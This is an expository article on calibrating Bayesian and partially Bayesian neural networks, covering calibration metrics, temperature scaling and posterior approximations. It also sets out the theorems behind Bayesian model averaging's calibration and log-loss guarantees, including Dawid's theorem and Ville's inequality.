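# Calibration of partially Bayesian neural networks and the guarantees of Bayesian model averaging

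## Calibration, Bayesian neural networks and model averaging

In a partially Bayesian neural network, some of the weights have a probability distribution and the rest have fixed values. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and an ordinary network ends up with one value for each. A Bayesian neural network keeps a range of plausible values and predicts by averaging the outputs they produce. People build such networks mainly because they want probabilities they can act on. These probabilities should be calibrated, meaning that if a classifier labels scans as benign with probability 0.95, about 95% of those scans should be benign. Giving every weight a distribution takes a lot of computation, so researchers have asked how much of the benefit remains when only one layer or a few directions in the space of weights are random.

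### What calibration means

Most of the deep-learning literature uses the definition that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, set out. For an input with true label $Y$, a classifier returns a predicted class $\hat Y$ and a confidence $\hat P$, the probability it assigns to that class. The classifier is calibrated if

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat Y = Y \mid \hat P = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \in [0,1].$$

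So about 80 of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 should be right. This condition concerns only the top class. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter condition, $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid f(X)] = f(X)$, where $f(X)$ is the whole vector of class probabilities and $Y$ is now a vector with a 1 for the class that occurred and 0 elsewhere. A three-class model can satisfy the top-class condition and still divide the remaining probability wrongly between the other two classes.

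Calibration differs from accuracy. Dawid (2018), in *On Individual Risk*, compares two weather forecasters in a place where it rains on half of all days. One ignores the weather and announces 50% every evening. The other has a crystal ball, announces either 0% or 100%, and is always right. Both are calibrated, but only the second forecaster's announcements help anyone plan. The equivalent of the first forecaster in classification is a model that ignores its input and gives every class the same probability. Huang (2026), in *Foundations of Reliable Inference*, points out that when all classes are equally common, such a model is perfectly calibrated but generally inaccurate.

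Dawid then strengthens the requirement until it separates the two forecasters. Suppose it rains only on odd-numbered days. The constant forecaster fails a check on those days alone, having announced 50% when it rained every time, while the crystal ball passes. Dawid's strongest version requires calibration on every subset of days that one could pick out using the forecaster's own information, such as Tuesdays that follow two wet days. Calibration scores for neural networks are almost always averages over a whole test set, so they correspond to the weak version. A diagnostic model could be calibrated over all patients while overstating the risk in one hospital and understating it in another.

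*Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) uses "sharpness" to mean the degree to which forecasts concentrate near 0 and 1. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, so a network that is 99% confident about everything is very sharp regardless of its accuracy. A good forecaster is as sharp as possible while staying calibrated.

Ranking is a further property, usually measured by the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. It depends only on the order of the scores, so replacing every probability $p$ by $p^2$ leaves it unchanged, although this would ruin the calibration of a calibrated model that makes forecasts strictly between 0 and 1. A forecaster who always states the base rate has an AUROC of 0.5, no better than chance.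 Sending the riskiest 1% of cases to a reviewer requires good ranking, but weighing the harm of a false alarm against that of a miss requires the probabilities themselves.

### Measuring calibration

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the standard summary. One sorts $n$ predictions by confidence into $M$ bins $B_1,\dots,B_M$, computes the accuracy and the mean confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size:

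$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions, 60 with confidence 0.9 and 40 with confidence 0.6, and each group forms a bin. If 48 of the 60 are right, accuracy in the first bin is 0.8 and the gap is 0.1. If 26 of the 40 are right, accuracy in the second is 0.65 and the gap is 0.05. The ECE is $0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.08$.

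If all 100 predictions are put in a single bin, mean confidence is 0.78, accuracy is 0.74, and the ECE drops to 0.04, although no prediction has changed. The model was overconfident in one group and underconfident in the other, and within a single bin these errors partly cancel. Wide bins can therefore hide miscalibration. Narrow bins can exaggerate it, because each contains few predictions. In a bin with 20 predictions whose true success rate is 0.8, chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.07 between the observed accuracy and 0.8. These gaps do not cancel across bins, because the ECE adds up absolute values. The problem gets worse when confidences pile up near 1, as they do for most networks. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* reports that one or two bins then typically contribute most of the ECE, and the others are sparsely populated.

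Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured this effect. They simulated a perfectly calibrated model whose confidence scores had the same distribution as those of a 110-layer image classifier, drew samples of 200 predictions, and computed the ECE with 15 bins of equal width, the most common choice. The true error was zero, but the estimates were systematically large. They found that the bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, which makes it hard to compare good methods with very good ones. Bins with equal numbers of predictions did better than bins of equal width, and the best number of bins grew with the sample size. They also used the usual ECE to choose the best of three correction methods for each of ten networks. The choice matched the one based on a more careful estimate of the true error for three of the networks. When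 they used an estimator that adapts the number of bins to the data, the choice matched for seven.

Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derived upper bounds on the bias of the binned ECE and used them to find the number of bins that minimises it. Berta and colleagues avoid bins by training a second model to correct the first one's probabilities, then measuring how much the correction reduces the loss on held-out data. The result never exceeds the true calibration error in expectation. Most published comparisons still use the binned ECE, and a difference of a percentage point on a small test set deserves little weight.

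Two other scores usually appear beside the ECE. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of minus the log of the probability given to what happened, and the Brier score is the average squared distance between the forecast and the outcome:

$$\mathrm{NLL}=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log p(y_i\mid x_i),\qquad \mathrm{Brier}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_{k=1}^K (p_{ik}-y_{ik})^2,$$

where $p_{ik}$ is the probability given to class $k$ on case $i$, and $y_{ik}$ is 1 if that class occurred and 0 otherwise. Lower is better for both. They differ chiefly in how they treat confident mistakes. A true class that received probability 0.001 costs 6.9 under the NLL, and the cost grows without limit as the probability shrinks, while the Brier cost of one case never exceeds 2.

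Both are proper losses, which means that a forecaster minimises the expected score by reporting the true probabilities. Every proper loss splits into two parts. Write $C=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid f(X)]$ for the class frequencies among the inputs that receive the same forecast. Then, as Berta and colleagues set out,

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X),Y)]=\mathbb{E}[d(f(X),C)]+\mathbb{E}[e(C)].$$

The term with $d$ is a calibration error. For the NLL, $d$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. For the Brier score, $d$ is squared distance. The term with $e$ is the uncertainty left once the forecasts are calibrated, which for the NLL is the entropy of $C$. This term falls when the forecasts separate cases that turn out differently.

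The 100 predictions above have an NLL of 0.588 (in natural logarithms) when scored as forecasts of whether the predicted class is right. Changing the confidences from 0.9 and 0.6 to the observed accuracies of 0.8 and 0.65 removes the calibration error and lowers the NLL to 0.559, so miscalibration accounted for 0.029. A forecaster that always gives 0.74, the overall success rate, also has an ECE of zero, but its NLL is 0.573. The NLL therefore distinguishes two forecasters that have the same ECE. However, a model can lower its NLL by becoming better informed while its calibration gets worse, so it is common to report both measures.

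### Overconfident networks and temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues drew wide attention to calibration by showing that the networks of 2017 were overconfident. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.53%, against 4.85% for a small network of 1990s design. Greater depth, greater width and weaker regularisation (a smaller penalty on large weights) raised the ECE in their experiments. Late in one training run, the test NLL rose while the test error fell from 29% to 27%, so the network's probabilities got worse as its accuracy improved. Berta and colleagues note that later architectures have only partly corrected the overconfidence.

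Temperature scaling is the repair that needs the least computation. A classifier computes a vector of raw scores $z$, the logits, and turns them into probabilities with the softmax function. Temperature scaling divides the logits by a single number $T$, which gives the probabilities $\mathrm{softmax}(z/T)$, and picks the $T$ with the lowest NLL on held-out data. Values of $T$ above 1 make the probabilities less extreme, and the predicted class never changes. On the 110-layer network, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%.

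Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, trace temperature scaling to a calibration test that the statistician David Cox published in 1958. They prove that no other linear transformation of the logits always preserves the predicted class. They also warn that if the classifier makes no mistakes on the held-out set, which can easily happen when the set is small, the best-fitting temperature is zero and every prediction becomes certain.

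Temperature scaling is the baseline that any more elaborate method has to beat, and some comparisons apply it to all the competitors first. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) applies it across families of image models, because a general tendency to over- or underconfidence can hide other trends. Temperature scaling cannot treat familiar and unfamiliar inputs differently, because two inputs with the same logits get the same correction even if one resembles thousands of training examples and the other resembles none. Bayesian methods aim to make that distinction.

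### Prior, posterior and the average over models

A Bayesian treatment begins with a prior $p(\theta)$, a distribution over the weights $\theta$ before any data arrive. Given training data $D=\{(x_i,y_i)\}$, Bayes' theorem turns it into the posterior:

$$p(\theta\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(D)},\qquad p(D\mid\theta)=\prod_i p(y_i\mid x_i,\theta).$$

Weight settings that explain the training labels well gain probability, and the others lose it. To predict the label of a new input $x$, one averages over the posterior. The result is the posterior predictive distribution:

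$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta\;\approx\;\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}p(y\mid x,\theta_s),\qquad \theta_s\sim p(\theta\mid D).$$

The integral has no closed form for a neural network, so in practice we approximate it with the sum on the right. We draw $S$ weight settings from the posterior, run the input through the network once with each, and average the $S$ probability vectors. The sampling error shrinks like $1/\sqrt S$, while the computation per prediction grows in proportion to $S$. Averaging the weights instead of the predictions would give a different result. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves the network's function unchanged, but the midpoint between the original and swapped weights has two identical units and usually computes a different function.

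Statisticians averaged over short lists of models long before anyone did so with neural networks. If one model has posterior probability 0.7 and predicts rain with probability 0.9, and another has posterior probability 0.3 and predicts 0.2, the averaged forecast is $0.7\times0.9+0.3\times0.2=0.69$. Bayesian Binning into Quantiles, one of the calibration methods that Guo and colleagues tested, corrects a classifier's probabilities by averaging over many ways of dividing them into bins, each weighted by its posterior probability. Averaging over a network's weights works the same way, except that each setting of the weights is a model and, because the weights are continuous, an integral replaces the sum. When models are sampled from the posterior, their predictions can be averaged equally, because a model with posterior probability 0.7 appears in about 70% of the draws.

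Averaging can also reduce confidence. The highest class probability in the averaged forecast never exceeds the average of the members' highest probabilities, and it is lower when the members favour different classes. This moves overconfident networks in the right direction, but not necessarily by the right amount. A theorem guarantees calibration when the posterior is exact and the prior and likelihood are correct, but Huang warns that misspecification, or too crude an approximation to the posterior, can undo the benefit.

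The average also makes it possible to divide uncertainty by source. Dubovik, Marszałek and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces*, give the usual decomposition, in which $H$ is entropy and $I$ is mutual information:

$$H[Y\mid x,D]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p(\theta\mid D)}\bigl[H[Y\mid x,\theta]\bigr]}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{I[Y;\theta\mid x,D]}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

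Aleatoric uncertainty is noise in the outcome itself, and the formula measures it by the average entropy of the individual models' forecasts. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing which model is right. It is large when the models disagree, and more data would reduce it. Suppose two equally probable models both assign an event probability 0.5. The total entropy is 0.693, all of it aleatoric. If one model instead assigns 0.99 and the other 0.01, the average forecast and the total entropy are unchanged, but the aleatoric part is only 0.056 and the epistemic part is 0.637. The epistemic term is always zero for a single network with fixed weights, with or without temperature scaling. A posterior that is too narrow also understates epistemic uncertainty, because it produces models that agree even on inputs unlike anything in the training data.

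### How the posterior is approximated

Exact inference is generally intractable for neural networks, and the methods in common use keep very different amounts of the posterior.

The maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate is the single weight setting with the highest posterior density. It maximises $\log p(D\mid\theta)+\log p(\theta)$, and with a Gaussian prior the second term is the usual penalty on large weights. Ordinary regularised training therefore searches for the MAP estimate and discards all information about how uncertain the weights are.

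The Laplace approximation restores that information after training. It replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on the MAP estimate $\hat\theta$, whose covariance is the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives of the regularised loss at $\hat\theta$. In directions where the loss curves sharply, the data constrain the weights tightly and the variance is small. The method needs no retraining, but it describes the posterior only near one solution, and even there the true posterior may not be close to Gaussian.

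Variational inference picks a family of simple distributions and searches it, by gradient descent, for the member $q$ that minimises the free energy

$$\mathcal F(q)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q}\bigl[-\log p(D\mid\theta)\bigr]+\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\bigr).$$

The first term falls as $q$ fits the data better, and the second grows as $q$ moves away from the prior. Minimising their sum is equivalent to minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $q$ to the posterior. In the popular mean-field version, $q$ is a Gaussian that treats the weights as independent, so it needs only a mean and a variance for each weight but cannot represent correlations between weights.

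Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws samples without assuming any such shape. It treats the weight vector as the position of a particle, gives the particle a random push, follows its motion across the landscape defined by the log posterior, and then accepts or rejects its final position. If run for long enough, HMC samples from the true posterior, so researchers use it as a reference. Each step along the path requires a gradient over the whole training set, so long runs on large networks need more compute than most researchers have.

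SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian) fits a Gaussian to the weights that stochastic gradient descent visits late in training, when a fairly high learning rate keeps it moving around a region of good solutions. The Gaussian's covariance combines a diagonal part and a low-rank part.

A deep ensemble averages, with equal weight, the predictions of several networks that have the same architecture but are trained separately from different random initial weights. It has no explicit posterior, and opinions differ on whether to call it Bayesian, but its prediction formula is the sum over $S$ settings given above, with $S$ often as small as five. The networks can end up in quite different regions of weight space, which a single Gaussian cannot cover. The method requires $S$ complete training runs.

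### Why make only some of the weights random

A Gaussian posterior over $d$ weights has a covariance matrix with $d^2$ entries. For a network of ten million weights, small by present standards, that is $10^{14}$ entries, or about 400 terabytes at four bytes each, and the Laplace approximation would have to invert a matrix of that size. The usual response is to simplify the matrix. A diagonal covariance has only $d$ entries but drops every correlation, and other schemes use low-rank matrices or build each layer's covariance from two small factors. Dubovik and colleagues observe that such simplifications somewhat reduce the quality of the results.

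One can instead keep the full covariance and treat fewer weights as random. With 1,000 random weights, the covariance matrix has a million entries and takes four megabytes. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) defines a partially stochastic network by splitting the parameters into a set $\Theta_S$ with a distribution and a set $\Theta_D$ with point estimates. Training can fit both sets together, or find all the weights first and then infer the distribution over $\Theta_S$. To predict, one holds $\Theta_D$ fixed and averages over $\Theta_S$.

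A partially Bayesian network can also place its posterior on a few directions in weight space instead of on individual weights. In subspace inference, the full weight vector is $w=\bar w+Pz$, where $\bar w$ is a trained solution, $P$ is a fixed matrix with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, and $z$ has $k$ coordinates. Only $z$ has a posterior, so the covariance has $k^2$ entries however large the network is. Every weight can still vary, but only in the $k$ directions that $P$ allows. Similarly, if only the parameters of low-rank adapters, the small trainable additions often used to fine-tune language models, have a posterior, the number of entries in the covariance is the square of the number of adapter parameters.

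In an opening demonstration, Sharma and colleagues trained a small network to its MAP estimate and then ran HMC twice, once over all the weights and once over only the first hidden layer's weights, with the rest fixed. They report that the partial version represented the uncertainty as well as the full one and trained about seven times faster.

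## What exact Bayesian model averaging guarantees

Statisticians sometimes say that Bayesian forecasts are calibrated by construction. Several theorems support a version of this claim, under quite different assumptions. All of them concern the exact average over the posterior, which the approximate methods used for neural networks only estimate.

### Calibration on average over the prior

The simplest guarantee rests on the strongest assumption. Suppose that the true weights $\theta^*$ are a random draw from the prior, and that the training data $D$ and the label $Y$ of a new input $X$ come from the network with those weights. Take a label that is either 0 or 1. The Bayesian forecast is then the conditional probability $q=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X,D]$, and

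$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid q]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X,D]\,\big|\,q\bigr]=\mathbb{E}[q\mid q]=q.$$

The first equality is the law of iterated expectation. Within each combination of input and training data that gives the forecast $q$, the average of $Y$ is $q$, so the average over all cases with that forecast is also $q$. For example, the event occurs in 80% of the cases with forecast 0.8. The argument holds for any amount of training data. With more than two classes, the same steps apply to the whole vector of class probabilities.

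We can check this with coin tosses. If the prior on a coin's bias (its chance of landing heads) is uniform between 0 and 1, the forecast of heads after $r$ heads in $n$ tosses is $(r+1)/(n+2)$. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) uses this example. After three heads in three tosses, the forecast is 0.8. Now imagine tossing each coin in a very large bag four times, where the coins' biases are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A quarter of the coins land heads on the first three tosses ($\int_0^1\theta^3\,d\theta=1/4$), and a fifth land heads on all four ($\int_0^1\theta^4\,d\theta=1/5$). Among the coins with forecast 0.8, the share that land heads on the fourth toss is therefore $(1/5)/(1/4)=0.8$, which matches the forecast.

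The guarantee fails for individual coins. A coin with bias 0.9 shows 0, 1, 2 or 3 heads in three tosses with probabilities 0.001, 0.027, 0.243 and 0.729, so its average forecast is

$$0.001\times0.2+0.027\times0.4+0.243\times0.6+0.729\times0.8=0.74.$$

The 0.9 coin lands heads 90% of the time whichever forecast it gets, so all four forecasts are too low. For a fair coin, the average forecast is 0.5, which is correct. But one time in eight the coin shows three heads and gets a forecast of 0.8, when its chance of heads on the next toss is still 0.5. These errors cancel only when averaged over all the coins in the bag, but they shrink with more data. For a coin with bias $\theta$, the average forecast falls short of $\theta$ by $(2\theta-1)/(n+2)$ after $n$ tosses, which for the 0.9 coin is 0.16 after three tosses and 0.008 after a hundred.

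The guarantee requires the right prior because the errors cancel only when averaged over that prior. Suppose half the coins in the bag have bias 0.9 and the other half have bias 0.1, but the forecaster still assumes a uniform spread. Nearly all the coins that show three heads then have bias 0.9. The forecaster predicts heads with probability 0.8 for these coins, but they land heads about 90% of the time. For neural networks, people usually choose a Gaussian prior on each weight, mostly for convenience, and few would claim that real labels come from a network with randomly drawn Gaussian weights. The guarantee also covers an average over all the problems the prior could generate, whereas someone training a diagnostic model has one data set with one underlying truth.

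The theorem is more directly useful for checking software, because in a simulation the programmer controls how the true parameter is generated. *Bayes is calibrated by construction*, from the guide to the Bayesian inference program Stan, describes the version for parameters. The programmer draws a parameter from the prior, simulates data from it, and computes posterior samples from the data. Given the data, the true parameter and the posterior samples all have the same distribution, so the rank of the true parameter among the samples is equally likely to take any value, and a 90% posterior interval contains the true parameter in 90% of simulations. If the ranks in many simulations are clearly uneven, the program is not computing the posterior correctly.

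A forecaster can be calibrated in this sense without using all the available information. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, prove that if a model's forecasts match the frequencies within each group of inputs it cannot tell apart, they also match within the larger groups that share a forecast. In their example, a calibrated forecast of 50% for a coin can come from a model that has identified the coin as fair or from one that cannot distinguish two kinds of coin with opposite biases. They call a model second-order calibrated if it also correctly estimates how much the true probabilities vary among the cases it cannot tell apart. An exact posterior is second-order calibrated when the prior and the model are right. In the evenly spread bag, the coins that show three heads have an average bias of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.16, and the posterior after three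 heads has the same mean and standard deviation.

### Dawid's theorem

Prior-averaged calibration concerns many imagined problems. Dawid's theorem of 1982 is about one long sequence of forecasts. A forecaster starts with a probability distribution $\Pi$ over everything that might be observed. Dawid asks only that $\Pi$ be coherent, meaning that it obeys the laws of probability, so that no one can combine bets the forecaster considers fair into a certain loss. Each evening the forecaster announces the probability of rain tomorrow, $f_i=\Pi(Y_i=1\mid\text{everything known so far})$. A critic then picks out test days by any rule that uses only information available before the outcome. Let $\xi_i$ be 1 if day $i$ is in the test set and 0 otherwise, and let $\nu_k$ be the number of test days up to day $k$. Dawid proved that, with $\Pi$-probability 1, if $\nu_k$ grows without limit, then

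$$\frac1{\nu_k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\xi_i\,(Y_i-f_i)\;\to\;0.$$

On the test days, the frequency of rain and the average forecast converge. If the critic picks the days with a forecast close to 30%, this convergence is calibration in the ordinary sense. The restriction on the critic is necessary because a critic who knew the outcomes could pick only dry days.

The proof shows that the sum $U_k=\sum_{i\le k}\xi_i(Y_i-f_i)/\nu_i$, leaving out any days before the first test day, is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value, given the past, equals its present value. On the evening before day $i$ the forecaster knows $\xi_i$, $\nu_i$ and $f_i$, and expects $Y_i$ to equal $f_i$, so each new term has mean zero. The variance of a 0–1 outcome is at most $1/4$, and the squared factors $1/\nu_i^2$ on the test days are $1,\tfrac14,\tfrac19,\dots$, which add up to at most $\pi^2/6$. The variance of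 $U_k$ therefore never exceeds $\pi^2/24\approx0.41$, and a martingale with bounded variance converges. The result above then follows from Kronecker's lemma.

The guarantee of calibration on a single long sequence requires the forecaster to learn each outcome before making the next forecast. Someone with a uniform prior on a coin's bias who must forecast 1,000 tosses in advance will write 0.5 every time, even though their own distribution gives a probability of about 0.8 that the frequency of heads will differ from 0.5 by more than 0.1. A trained network similarly labels a whole test set without being updated on any of the answers. This makes little difference when there is plenty of training data, because the answers would hardly change the posterior. But with little training data, even a forecaster with the right prior and an exact posterior can be visibly miscalibrated on one large test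 set.

The probability in the theorem is $\Pi$, the forecaster's own, so a coherent forecaster must be certain of being calibrated but may still be wrong. The statistician Joseph Kadane, in a comment printed with the paper, imagined a person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. This person is coherent and therefore certain of being calibrated, but Kadane expected a few days of real weather to refute the forecasts. Oakes (1985) and Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, show that every forecaster fails to be calibrated on some sequences.

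Dawid thought this certainty was a problem for the theory of coherence. Suppose a forecaster announces a median for each day's maximum temperature, and over many years 80% of the temperatures exceed their medians. Under $\Pi$, each day's temperature exceeds its median with probability one half, independently of the earlier days. The forecaster must therefore attribute the record to chance, however long it gets. Correcting the forecasts using the record, as temperature scaling does for a network, would be incoherent, because the original forecast already took the record into account. Kadane replied that no finite record can contradict a claim about a limit, and that a person who had fully worked out $\Pi$ would already have decided how to respond to such a record.

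Dawid considers the dilemma harmless when the forecaster is a statistical system, such as a program for medical diagnosis. People trust such a system only while it seems to work, and they modify or discard it once its predictions clearly conflict with the outcomes. In his later article on individual risk, Dawid uses calibration in this way, as a minimal sanity check. If a forecaster fails the check, an event has occurred that had probability 0 under the forecaster's own distribution, which discredits that distribution.

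The forecaster's confidence is justified if the model is right. Suppose the forecaster averages over a family of distributions with a prior that covers the whole family, the data come from one member, and enough data would identify that member. Dawid points out that, under weak conditions, the posterior then converges to the true member, and that the forecasts are calibrated in the long run with probability 1 under the true distribution.

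Ordinary calibration is a weak test of whether the model family is right. Suppose each toss of a coin repeats the previous result with probability 0.8. A forecaster who assumes the tosses are independent, and who gives the probability of heads as $(r+1)/(n+2)$ after $r$ heads in $n$ tosses, will settle near 0.5. About half of all tosses land heads, so the forecasts look calibrated. Dawid suggests selecting the tosses that follow a head. Of these, 80% land heads, but the forecasts are still near 0.5.

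Dawid reports that if two forecasters share the same information, and both pass every such test that it allows, their forecasts must agree in the limit. In *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023) caution that the two may still disagree substantially on any finite set of data, and they propose a procedure for that setting. If two models disagree on many cases, one can find a large group of cases where their average predictions also differ, measure the actual frequency there, and correct a model that got it wrong. Each correction lowers that model's squared error, so the process stops after a limited number of rounds, with two models that agree on almost every case. They stress that the models may agree while still being inaccurate.

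### A bound on log loss for any data

Another guarantee assumes nothing about where the data come from. It limits the total log loss, which is the NLL before dividing by the number of cases. Take a finite or countable list of models with prior weights $w_1,w_2,\dots$ that add up to 1. The models predict labels $y_1,y_2,\dots$ one at a time, and the forecaster updates the posterior after each label. Write $p_k(y_{1:t})$ for the probability that model $k$ assigns to the first $t$ labels, given the inputs. The average over the posterior assigns the next label the probability

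$$\bar p(y_t\mid y_{1:t-1})=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,p_k(y_{1:t})}{\sum_k w_k\,p_k(y_{1:t-1})}.$$

When we multiply these probabilities for $t=1,\dots,T$, each denominator cancels the numerator before it. What remains is the probability of the whole sequence under the prior mixture, and a sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them:

$$\bar p(y_{1:T})=\sum_j w_j\,p_j(y_{1:T})\;\ge\;w_k\,p_k(y_{1:T}).$$

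Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

$$\bar L_T\;\le\;L_{k,T}+\log\frac1{w_k},$$

where $\bar L_T$ is the total log loss of the average and $L_{k,T}$ is that of model $k$. The result is an old one, which *Scale-free Unconstrained Online Learning for Curved Losses* (2022) traces to work by Dawid in 1984.

With 1,000 models of equal prior weight, the Bayesian model average's total log loss exceeds the best model's by at most $\log 1000\approx6.9$, over any number of predictions. Over 10,000 predictions, that is at most about 0.0007 per prediction. The bound holds even if an adversary picks the labels and every model is wrong.

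For continuous weights this form is useless, because any single weight setting has prior probability zero and the extra term is infinite. Kakade and Ng (2004), in *Online Bounds for Bayesian Algorithms*, compare the average with a distribution $Q$ over weights instead. Let $L_{Q,T}$ be the expected total loss of a forecaster who draws one weight setting from $Q$ and uses it throughout. By Bayes' theorem, the ratio of $p(y_{1:T}\mid\theta)$ to $\bar p(y_{1:T})$ equals the ratio of the posterior density $p_T(\theta)$ to the prior density $p_0(\theta)$, so

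$$\bar L_T-L_{Q,T}=\int Q(\theta)\log\frac{p_T(\theta)}{p_0(\theta)}\,d\theta=\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p_0)-\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p_T).$$

The last term is never negative, and dropping it leaves

$$\bar L_T\le L_{Q,T}+\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p_0).$$

The right-hand side is the free energy that variational inference minimises. It is smallest when $Q$ is the posterior, where it equals the total log loss of the exact Bayesian average.

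If $Q$ is the prior restricted to a region of a network's weight space, the KL term is the logarithm of 1 over the prior probability of that region. For a region with a prior probability of one in a million, the total loss of the model average is at most 13.8 higher than the average total loss under $Q$. The bound is therefore better when a large region of weight space predicts well than when good predictions require very exact weights.

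Kakade and Ng worked out the cost for models that depend on the input only through a linear function $\theta^\top x$, such as logistic regression. Let the prior be Gaussian with variance $\nu^2$ for each of $n$ parameters, let the inputs have length at most 1, and let $c$ be an upper limit on the curvature of the loss. Then, for every parameter vector $\theta^*$,

$$\bar L_T\le L_{\theta^*,T}+\frac{\|\theta^*\|^2}{2\nu^2}+\frac n2\log\Bigl(1+\frac{Tc\nu^2}{n}\Bigr).$$

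This result comes from taking $Q$ to be a Gaussian centred on $\theta^*$. A narrow $Q$ predicts almost as well as $\theta^*$ but is far from the prior in KL divergence, while a wide $Q$ is closer to the prior but predicts worse. The chosen width minimises the sum of the prediction loss and the KL divergence.

With 10 parameters, $c=\nu=1$ and 10,000 cases, the last term is about 35, or 0.0035 per case. With a million parameters it is about 4,975, or 0.5 per case. Always predicting 50% gives a log loss of 0.693 per case, so the bound guarantees very little with that many parameters. *Worst-Case Bounds for Gaussian Process Models* (Kakade, Seeger and Foster, 2005) extended the approach to Gaussian processes, which put a prior directly on functions and have infinitely many dimensions. *Risk and Regret of Hierarchical Bayesian Learners* (2015) extended it to hierarchical priors, which have unknown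 parameters of their own.

The guarantees for the MAP estimate are weaker. For logistic regression with a prior standard deviation of at most 0.5, Kakade and Ng could show only that the total loss of the MAP estimate is at most four times that of the best parameter vector, plus terms like those above. For linear regression, they found data on which the extra squared loss of the MAP estimate grows in proportion to the number of cases. They explain that the MAP estimate does not account for the uncertainty in its predictions, whereas the Bayesian average gives less weight to errors where its predictions were uncertain.

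The log-loss bound is relative, so it does not guarantee calibration. If every model on the list is overconfident, the bound guarantees only that the average does about as well as the best of them. Adding better-calibrated models to the list strengthens the guarantee. For example, we can replace each model with ten copies at different temperatures and divide its prior weight equally among them. This adds $\log 10\approx2.3$ to the bound in total, and the bound now compares the average with the best model at the best of its ten temperatures.

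If the labels do come from one of the models, say model $k$, the bound also limits the errors in the forecast probabilities. For yes-or-no outcomes, the average's expected extra log loss on the next case, given the past, is the KL divergence between the true probability and the average's forecast. By Pinsker's inequality, this is at least twice the squared difference between the two. The expected sum of the squared errors over all cases is therefore at most $\tfrac12\log(1/w_k)$. For a prior weight of 0.001 this is 3.45, so the expected number of forecasts that miss the true probability by more than 0.1 is at most 345, however long the sequence. This holds whichever model is true, not just on average over the prior, but if the true model has a tiny prior weight, the forecasts may take many cases to become accurate.

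### How far the true model's weight can fall

When one of countably many models is true, unlucky data can lower the forecaster's probability for it, but Francetich and Kreps (2014), in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, prove that its expected posterior probability is never lower than its prior probability. In their example, Alice gives probability 0.9 to a six-sided die being fair and 0.1 to its being loaded so that a five comes up with probability $1/5$ and each other face with probability $4/25$. If the die is loaded, there is an 80% chance that the first throw is not a five, in which case her probability that it is loaded falls from 0.1 to 0.0964. Averaged over all possible throws, however, that probability rises slightly, to 0.10064.

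A stronger statement follows from the behaviour of the inverse of this probability. Let $w^*$ be the prior weight of the true model, $w^*_t$ its posterior weight after $t$ labels, and $p^*$ the probabilities it assigns. Bayes' theorem gives

$$R_t:=\frac{w^*}{w^*_t}=\frac{\bar p(y_{1:t})}{p^*(y_{1:t})}.$$

The next label $y$ multiplies $R_t$ by $\bar p(y\mid y_{1:t})/p^*(y\mid y_{1:t})$. Since the labels really come from $p^*$, the expected value of the next ratio is

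$$\mathbb{E}[R_{t+1}\mid y_{1:t}]=\sum_{y:\,p^*(y\mid y_{1:t})>0}p^*(y\mid y_{1:t})\,R_t\,\frac{\bar p(y\mid y_{1:t})}{p^*(y\mid y_{1:t})}=R_t\sum_{y:\,p^*(y\mid y_{1:t})>0}\bar p(y\mid y_{1:t})\le R_t.$$

A supermartingale is a sequence whose expected next value is at most its present value. If the true model gives positive probability to every outcome to which the average does, the last sum is 1 and $R_t$ is a martingale. In betting terms, $R_t$ is the wealth of a gambler who starts with one unit and bets according to the average's forecasts against a bookmaker who offers the true odds. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) gives the same short argument for the odds between two models.

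The French mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that such a gambler rarely gets rich. Suppose that the gambler stops as soon as $R_t$ reaches $1/\delta$, or at time $T$ if this has not happened. No stopping rule can raise the expectation of a supermartingale, so the expected wealth on stopping is at most the initial 1. It is also at least $1/\delta$ times the probability of having reached $1/\delta$, because wealth is never negative. That probability is therefore at most $\delta$, and since this is true for every $T$,

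$$\mathbb{P}\bigl(R_t\ge 1/\delta\ \text{for some }t\bigr)\le\delta.$$

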